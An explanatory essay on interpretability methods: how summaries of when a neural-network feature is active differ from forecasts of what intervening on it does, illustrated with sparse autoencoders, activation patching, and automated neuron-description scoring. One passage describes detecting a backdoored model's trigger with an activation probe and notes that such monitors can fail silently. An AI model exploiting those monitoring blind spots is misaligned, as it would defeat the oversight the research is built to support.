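# When an interpretability explanation predicts the effects of interventions on a neural network

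## Explanations that summarise and explanations that forecast

Interpretability researchers study which quantities inside a neural network go with which concepts, and how the network gets from its input to its output. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the (often billions of) numbers that determine what the network computes, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. They often report the result as a short statement about one internal part, such as "this feature is active on text about birds". That could mean that the feature tends to be active when birds come up, or that altering it would change what the network writes about birds. The second claim needs different evidence, and descriptions that are right about when a feature is active are often wrong about what it does.

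### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. It computes the logits by passing the input through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a $d$-dimensional vector $h$.

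Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and then adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term moves information between token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the information at each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a researcher can examine what one component contributed, or change that contribution and run the rest of the model.

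A neuron is a single coordinate in the hidden layer of an MLP. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also work with directions, which are vectors in a layer's activation space. One can read a direction $v$ by projecting the activation $h$ onto it, giving $v^\top h$, or write it by adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a single direction works for both reading and writing for many concepts. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

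A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that looks for useful directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers $z$, the latents, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Each latent $i$ has two vectors. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ governs when the latent is active, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, written $f_i$, is what the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. The training objective has no term for how the language model later uses $h$.

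A neuron, a direction or an SAE latent counts as a feature once someone gives it a meaning. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, only for structures that both predict a concept and causally matter to it. The looser sense is more convenient when the causal role is in dispute, because it leaves that question open.

### Changing an activation

An intervention sets or alters an internal value during a run and lets the rest of the network compute from it. Most of the experiments in this field use one of these:

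- Ablation removes a feature, for instance $z_i \leftarrow 0$. Instead of zero, some researchers use the feature's average value or its value on another input.
- An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, runs the network on input $x$ while giving part $S$ the value it takes on another input $x'$: $h_S(x) \leftarrow h_S(x')$.
- Steering adds a direction with some strength $\alpha$: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. Holding a feature at a high value also counts.

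If an explanation specifies the output that should follow each interchange intervention, researchers can score it by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the fraction of interventions that give the predicted output. If 80 out of 100 interventions do so, the IIA is 0.8.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

A summary is a claim that a feature's activation correlates with a concept on some set of inputs. A forecast is a claim about what the network will output on a given input after a given change. We can test a summary by observing unaltered runs (an observational test), but to test a forecast we have to make the change (an interventional test).

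The distinction comes from causal inference, where Judea Pearl sorts questions onto a ladder with three rungs. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to a chat model that refuses some requests. On the rung of association, a researcher records a layer's activations on prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and finds that the activations predict refusal. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusals.

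On the rung of intervention, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with $\tilde{h}$ and compares the resulting refusal rate, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, with the ordinary rate, $p(y)$. The $do$ marks a value that the researcher imposed. The result supports a claim about the replacements and prompts tested. It does not establish that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

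The counterfactual rung concerns a single case, such as what change to the activation would have produced a refusal on a prompt where the jailbreak worked. Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims in the field rest on evidence from the rung below, since a real counterfactual needs a model of what stays fixed when the value changes. This seems right for claims about concepts, such as "had the model not taken the request for fiction, it would have refused", but less clearly right for claims about the activations themselves. A researcher who has the weights can switch off random sampling, rerun the same prompt with one number changed, and look at the answer. An ordinary intervention is therefore enough to test a forecast about a particular change to the activations on a particular input.

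Much of the confusion sits in the word "encoded". Information is encoded in a layer if something can extract it, and the usual extractor is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the activations. Information is used if the model's later computation depends on it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues separated the two in 2021 with amnesic probing. They took the direction $w$ that a probe relies on and projected it out,

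$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

repeated this with fresh probes, and then measured how much the model's behaviour changed. As a control they removed the same number of random directions. They concluded, in the account that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) gives of the work, that a probe's performance does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

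### A network with two units

A network small enough to work by hand makes the gap exact. Let a concept $c$ be either 0 or 1. Units A and B both equal $c$, and the output is

$$y = 3A + 0B$$

On unaltered runs nothing tells the units apart. Each is 1 exactly when $c$ is 1, and each correlates perfectly with both the concept and the output. "Active when $c$ is present" is a flawless summary of either one. Interventions separate them at once:

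| Input | Change | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | A set to 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $c = 1$ | B set to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $c = 0$ | A set to 1 | 0 | 3 |
| $c = 0$ | B set to 1 | 0 | 0 |

More observation would not have helped. Suppose someone who cannot see the weights tries to recover them from the runs by fitting $y = w_A A + w_B B$. Since A and B are equal on every run, the data determine only the sum, $w_A + w_B = 3$. The pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (10, −7) all fit perfectly, however many runs are observed. A single ablation is enough to recover both weights, because setting A to 0 when $c$ is 1 lowers the output by exactly $w_A$.

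Interchange interventions give a score for the same difference. If B carries $c$ to the output, giving B its value from a second input should produce the second input's output. Of the four ordered pairs of inputs, this prediction holds for the two in which both inputs have the same $c$, because the swap changes nothing, and fails for the other two. B therefore gets an IIA of 0.5, compared with 1 for A. If only the pairs that differ in $c$ are counted, B gets 0. An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were counted.

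Real models seem to contain many features like B. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating SAE features that both a probe and the model used flipped the output substantially more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe used.

### Predictive of what

An explanation is predictive only relative to a set of interventions, a set of inputs and a choice of what to measure. This is true even of "A controls the output and B does nothing" in this example. If the network had a second output equal to $2B$, changing B would change that output. If A were set to 10, a value it never takes without intervention, the formula would give 30, but in a real network with nonlinear layers nobody could infer the result at 10 from tests at 0 and 1.

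*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this into a formal definition. It fixes a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, then requires that

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of output $y$ and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the explanation implied before anyone ran the altered network. The definition gives no guarantee for interventions outside the family. Nor does success with one kind of intervention settle the others: *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that an attention head can pass both decoding and ablation tests and still need a matched interventional test before anyone assigns it a semantic role.

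The choice of inputs can matter even when everyone agrees that a unit is causal. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, with training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine article "el". It could be a doctor neuron, which would mean that the model infers gender from profession, or a male neuron, which would imply no such bias. Both readings fit every training sentence but lead to different predictions for a sentence about a male nurse, so distinguishing them requires inputs unlike the training data.

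### Which standard to ask for

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability should meet a higher standard than fitting the data, but they propose different standards. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of rival explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out. In the two-unit network, before any ablation, that set is every pair of weights that sums to 3. By this standard, the text labels that automated tools write for SAE features are first-rung evidence, because they predict when a feature will be active on new text but don't confirm its causal role.

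Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers make claims that are stronger than their methods support. It covered 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% used language from a higher rung than the method had reached. Typically, a paper had patched some activations and then referred to "the circuit" for a behaviour. The figure needs some care because language models did the annotation, with human checks on part of it, and because the coding scheme puts "encodes" on the top rung, although many authors use it to mean only "is decodable". A stricter count gives 47%. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of wording, and it is not evidence that half of the findings are false.

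In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call work actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability research. They grade it on how concretely it specifies an action and how well it validates that action. Their standard partly depends on forecasts, because they count an explanation as faithful if intervening on the components it names produces the predicted changes and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. For example, someone who has worked out a model's sorting algorithm should be able to make it swap two chosen items. They also want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. Even a perfectly accurate forecast can fail that comparison if adding a sentence to the prompt does the same job with less effort.

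An explanation can also support a decision without forecasting any intervention, and monitoring is the clearest case. Unit B detects $c$ perfectly, so someone who only wants to know whether $c$ is present has no reason to prefer A. Barez and colleagues describe a realistic example from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a model with a hidden backdoor. The model behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers took the model's average activation on "yes" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average on "no" answers. They used no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. Projection onto the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random untriggered one). Whether the model itself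 uses that direction made no difference to the detector. However, a change in the inputs or further training could break the correlation that this kind of detection relies on. B would then stop tracking $c$, and nothing in the output would reveal the failure.

Summaries also suggest where to intervene. Both position papers accept weaker evidence for exploration, and Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 account of MLP layers as key-value memories, which proposed no particular action but steered later researchers towards methods for editing what a model knows. A large part of the argument is about resources. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) notes that a probe sweep takes far fewer resources than an intervention sweep, so it makes sense to use probes to narrow the search. The same work found informative probes in two models that handle both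 images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening on a single direction had a clear effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but no reliable effect in BAGEL, where widening the intervention to a larger subspace did not produce a selective effect either.

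## How a feature description is tested on activations and by intervention

A small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and an SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers now use other language models to write most of the descriptions. They usually use language models to check the descriptions too, and nearly all of these checks are observational, testing whether a description fits the feature's activations on ordinary text. A 2023 audit also intervened on the neurons and found that descriptions with high scores were little better than chance at picking out the neurons that mattered to the output.

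### From strong activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They wanted a short text for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and they used GPT-4 to produce and grade it:

1. Run a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation at every token.
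2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts on which one neuron was most active, and ask what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token of some excerpts. This step is known as simulation.
4. Compare the predictions with the measured activations.

The comparison is a Pearson correlation over all the tokens in all the excerpts. With $a_t$ for the measured activation at token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ for the prediction,

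$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Multiplying all the predictions by 10 would leave the score unchanged, so GPT-4 only has to predict the activations' relative sizes.

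Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, published under the same title, the researchers acknowledge that the method describes only what a neuron responds to, not its downstream effects. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely at the start of the next word, or it might help count sentences, and "active on full stops" fits both. The team also tried scoring descriptions by ablation, but other researchers took up the simulation method.

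Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that SAE latents don't need this much detail. A latent is zero on almost all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active, and a description can be graded as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and a set of excerpts, and picks out the excerpts on which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens fit the description. Using Llama 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each would cost about \$590 with detection, \$3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation and \$18,700 with token-by-token simulation. The cheaper scores don't seem to be worse, since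 their rank correlations with human ratings were 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

Paulo and colleagues also varied which excerpts they gave the describing model. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations are short and specific, but they miss much of the text on which the feature is moderately active. Sampling from the full range of activations covers more of that text, but the resulting description is sometimes too broad to mean much.

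Pipelines from late 2026 mostly sample examples from across the range of activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each write descriptions and test the other's by detection. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a description of at most 20 words from ten documents, then guesses which band of activation strength each of 50 documents came from. The score is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bands. These pipelines differ in detail but still follow the basic 2023 procedure.

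In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that these scores depend quite a lot on the pipeline rather than the feature. They reran the scoring on SAEs for two language models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the describing model and the wording. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another, for both simulation and detection scores. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable under every variation, even though it agrees well with human raters.

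Fuzzing tests can also contain a shortcut that lets a scorer do well without using the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for feature descriptions, and found that the code highlighted more tokens in inactive examples (3.6 on average) than in active ones (1.9). A rule that only counts highlighted tokens, given the count used for inactive examples, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 0.969. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the highlighting no longer revealed which examples were active, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun hardly changed. That scorer therefore probably wasn't using the shortcut, but a high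 fuzzing score on the original tests still didn't prove that the description had helped.

One control is to shuffle the descriptions among the features. Chen got a mean simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, using one commercial scorer on ordinary stretches of text. I think this is decent evidence that automated descriptions carry information about activations, even if the exact scores are hard to compare between papers.

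### Why the score forgives broad descriptions

Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten excerpts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a badly wrong description can get a perfect score on such a sample. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but the five strong excerpts all contain "2000", where its prediction is correct. The mistake will normally affect the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001".

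Let $p$ be the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain "2001". One random excerpt lacks it with probability $1 - p$, and five independent excerpts all lack it with probability $(1-p)^5$. The chance of catching the mistake is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^5 = 5p - 10p^2 + \dots \approx 5p$$

when $p$ is small. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%, and in the other 99.5% of cases the description can score 1. A 95% chance of catching the mistake would take roughly 3,000 random excerpts.

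Detection scoring uses more examples, but far fewer than that. With 50 random inactive excerpts and the same $p$, the chance is still only about 5%. This is a good reason for the additional test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which draws inactive examples from text where a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Such text is much more likely to contain the near misses that a broad description wrongly includes.

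*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the general problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

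| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a feature activates on mentions of pets and nothing else. Checking only the inputs that strongly activate it measures recall, the share of those inputs that fit the description. Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", so it doesn't penalize a description for being too broad. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. It is 1 even for "dog", which is too narrow.

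Oikarinen and colleagues then took neurons with known or well-fitting concepts, doubled the number of inputs labelled as containing the concept by giving random inputs the same label, and counted how often each score fell. Correlation on a uniform sample fell for 99.9% of neurons, but on a sample that was half strong activations and half random inputs, it fell for only 60%. The usual summaries of a detection test did no better, with the area under the ROC curve falling for 59% of neurons and balanced accuracy for 54%. These scores fail mainly on rare concepts, which matters for SAEs because they are trained so that each latent activates rarely.

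### What the best descriptions got right

Huang and colleagues designed their observational test to catch both kinds of error. Roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the top 0.6%, had descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of them. To test whether each neuron was active on text that fit its description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence around each one. To test the reverse, the researchers searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the description.

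With $E$ for the test strings that fit the description and $A$ for those on which the activation is above zero, the measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Average precision was 0.64, so the neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the strings that should have activated it. Average recall was 0.50, so about half of the strings that did activate it did not fit the description. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for random pairings of neurons and descriptions. The descriptions were therefore informative, but they were the best of 307,200.

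The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1. I wouldn't read too much into this, because every neuron in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation can easily vanish over such a narrow range. But it does mean that among descriptions scoring above 0.8, a higher score doesn't indicate greater accuracy. The recall measure is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the strongest activations.

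But the individual errors suggest that thresholds are not the only problem. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence, and active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". It seems to respond to something like the object of "on", which is often a day. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on "drastic", "major" and "enormous" as on their opposites. Huang and colleagues found at least six cases involving antonyms among 100 descriptions they checked by hand. More often, the unexplained activations formed a coherent concept unrelated to the description, as expected if a single neuron helps represent several things.

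Descriptions of spelling and other surface forms had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest. Combining neurons also helped, but choosing them by their descriptions added little. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the 16 neurons whose descriptions were closest to the concept, F1 rose to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer.

### Vague wording and narrow datasets

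Judging whether a description is right requires deciding what it covers, which is often unclear. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Descriptions also commonly give a general concept followed by "specifically" and a narrower one. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. People could resolve the ambiguity with a follow-up question, but in an automated pipeline the score depends on the scoring model's unstated interpretation.

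Vagueness is an even bigger problem when predicting the effects of interventions. "Numerical values" could describe both an early neuron that is active whenever a number appears and a later one that helps to compare two numbers, but changing each neuron would have different effects. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, and they used small pattern-matching programs to decide which strings fit a description of spelling. It is much harder to see what program could replace a description like "words expressing appreciation".

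Rewording alone seems to matter less. Van der Ben and colleagues found that simulation and detection scores stayed fairly steady when they paraphrased a description and kept the test examples fixed. A paraphrase of a vague description is presumably just as vague, so this doesn't show that the scoring models interpreted vague descriptions correctly.

A clear description of a neuron may hold only for the dataset it was based on. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They defined a neuron as one of the 768 coordinates of the final-layer vector that BERT produces for a sentence. In each of several datasets, they looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221. Each dataset showed a different pattern, which on its own would have supported a confident description. In questions from Quora,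 the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they were about events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

The researchers annotated 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also annotated random directions in the same space. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the lists of strongest examples for neurons and 82% for random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. So a clear pattern among these examples is not evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary direction.

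Their explanation is mostly geometric. Sentences from the four datasets lie in different regions of BERT's activation space, which a linear classifier can tell apart, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but what they have in common depends on the dataset. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there, which is a further cause. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more frequent along a direction wherever one starts, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only within the region that a dataset occupies. A dataset-level description therefore gives no reason to expect that adding the direction to steer a model will produce the named concept on inputs from outside that dataset.

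The problem persists with SAEs and larger models. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments on Apertus-8B, the choice of corpus accounted for half of the variance in detection scores. Some of this variance is legitimate, because a feature for programming code should look different on Wikipedia. But the ten features with the best simulation scores on one general web corpus overlapped less than expected by chance with the ten best on another, which is hard to explain by features specialising in certain kinds of text.

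### Swapping activations between prompts

For the interventional test, Huang and colleagues needed tasks in which the correct output depends on the concept in the description. They also required GPT-2 XL to get every case right without intervention, so that they could attribute any wrong answer afterwards to the intervention.

Their example is the prompt "The year after Y is", which should be followed by Y + 1. To test a neuron described as "years", an interchange intervention runs the model on a base prompt with the year 2023 but sets the neuron to the activation it has on a source prompt with the year 2000. If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron did not carry the year, or at least not by itself. For every pair of prompts, the predicted output is the model's output on the source prompt, and the IIA is scored against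 it.

The experiments used six concepts with two tasks each. For numbers, the model had to convert miles to kilometres or say whether one year came before or after another. For locations, it had to name a country's capital or the city where a landmark stands. The other four concepts were verbs, personal names, time expressions and plurals. Each task had at least 30 strings to fill its template, which the researchers combined into 256 random pairs of base and source prompts. They used two tasks per concept partly because descriptions can be vague, and two neurons with the same description might have different functions. The six concepts cover about 80,000 of the GPT-4 descriptions, or 27% of the total, so the pool of neurons was much larger than in the observational test.

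Because a concept is probably spread over many neurons, Huang and colleagues swapped groups of them. They ranked the neurons, took the top K per cent, swapped all of those at once and measured the IIA, for values of K from 1 to 100. In the first 24 layers they made the swap at the tokens that express the concept, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. They compared three ways of ranking:

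- by GPT-4's score for a description that names the concept;
- by measured correlation, which favours neurons with high activations on tokens that express the concept and low activations on the other tokens in the test prompts;
- at random.

Neurons chosen by measured correlation did far better than neurons chosen by description, which did about as well as random ones except on numbers. On numbers, neurons chosen by description did better than random ones but still much worse than those chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Neurons in middle and later layers had an effect only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer in the predicted way on any task.

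I think the test requires more of an individual neuron than its description implies. A neuron with exactly the same activation on every year would fit the description "years" perfectly, but swapping its value on 2023 for its value on 2000 would change nothing. Such a neuron could still help the model recognise that it is dealing with a year, and ablation would be a better way to find out. A low IIA here therefore doesn't show that a neuron has no causal role. This doesn't explain the ranking, however. Measured correlation also selects neurons only for being active on the concept in general, whether or not they distinguish one year from another, and the groups selected this way still included some with a large effect.

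The difference more likely comes from the quality of the measurement. Huang and colleagues computed the correlation directly from every neuron's activations on the task's own tokens. A GPT-4 score is based on ten excerpts of general text and on a description that turns activations into words, which are then turned back into numbers. The comparison unfairly favors the correlation, because a description is supposed to hold for all text, while the correlation only has to hold for a few templates. Still, a carefully measured correlation can narrow down where to intervene, even though it can't establish what the intervention will do. In the two-unit network, a search by correlation would have returned both A and B and excluded units that don't track $c$. A single ablation would then distinguish A from B.

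The narrowing was modest in this case. A fifth of a layer in GPT-2 XL is still about 1,280 neurons, too many to show what any one of them does.

### Class-selective units in image networks

Researchers on image classifiers had already run into a conflict between what a unit responds to and what its removal does. Many units in these networks are active mainly on one class of image, and it seemed natural to assume that the network relies on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked by ablation. They measured how selective each unit is with the index

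$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that treats all classes alike, and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. They then held each unit at zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

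Selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing a unit. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network that reads handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The negative correlation means that removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Results from a much larger network trained on ImageNet did not support the assumption either. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may not be necessary for good performance.

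Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. One network they tested was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points, so almost any damage confined to a few classes has little effect on the average.

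Many units in the same layer as the bed unit also affected particular classes. For more than half of the layer's units, ablation lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. The worst-hit classes matched the pictures that activated the unit, which matters because picking out the worst-hit class after the fact will always find some drop. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but found that it is a good guide to the largest damage in any single class.

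Both sets of results hold, because they concern different outputs. The description "this unit responds to beds" predicted mistakes about bedrooms fairly well but overall accuracy poorly. The GPT-2 XL descriptions had no comparable success, perhaps partly because the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer are close to the output, where a picture of a bed and the answer "bedroom" are nearly the same thing. In a language model, the text that activates a feature can be quite different from the text it promotes, so a description of one may reveal little about the other.

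Removing units one at a time is also a limited test. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that if several units do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

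Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn its task. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing selectivity during training, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts. They found that networks did not need selective units to perform well, and that in some cases learning them made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity does matter to learning in the first few passes through the training data.

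## Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

An SAE latent's encoder vector determines when the latent is active, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the model's activations. A latent can therefore be active on one kind of text and push the model towards producing another. Most published descriptions cover only when a latent is active.

### An encoder that detects and a decoder that writes

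Training an SAE encourages these two vectors to be similar but doesn't require it. The encoder only has to find a reliable sign that a pattern is present, while the decoder has to rebuild the whole pattern. Suppose activations have two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, where $h_1$ is 1 on text about business rivalry and $h_2$ is the amount by which the activation raises the logit of "war". Military text gives $h = (0, 1)$. Text about business rivalry gives $(1, 1)$, because phrases like "price war" are common there, and all other text gives $(0, 0)$. An SAE with two latents can rebuild all three exactly:

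$$z_1 = h_1, \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - h_1), \qquad \hat h = z_1\,(1, 1) + z_2\,(0, 1)$$

Latent 1 is active only on business rivalry, and its encoder ignores $h_2$. But its decoder direction is $(1, 1)$, so setting $z_1$ to 3 on unrelated text raises the logit of "war" by 3. "Active on text about business rivalry" is a perfect summary of this latent's activations, but nobody could guess the effect on "war" from it.

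Steering bypasses the encoder. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do SAE research, uses the latent's decoder direction as the steering vector. The model's output then depends on that direction and on how later layers respond to it.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give a similar real example. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Someone who had only the activation-based description would expect steering to produce business news.

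### Writing descriptions from effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual activation-based descriptions with two kinds of effect-based description. A language model, GPT-4o mini in most cases, writes each short description from raw evidence about the feature, and the methods differ only in the evidence it receives.

Vocabulary projection uses the model's own map from activations to tokens. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token and converts the final residual stream into logits, after a rescaling step called LayerNorm. Applying both to the feature's direction $v_f$ gives one number per token:

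$$w = W_U\, \text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

A high entry in $w$ means that the direction would promote that token if it reached the end of the network unchanged. The method gives GPT-4o mini the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest entries. It needs a single matrix multiplication, with no text and no intervention. It leaves out whatever later layers do with the direction, which may be why it works worse for features in early layers.

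Token change instead measures the feature's effect on token logits. The researchers ran the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value, and averaged the change in every token's logit over all positions and prompts. GPT-4o mini then described the feature from the tokens whose logits changed most. This method includes the feature's effects through later layers as well as its direct effect, but it requires a second run of the model.

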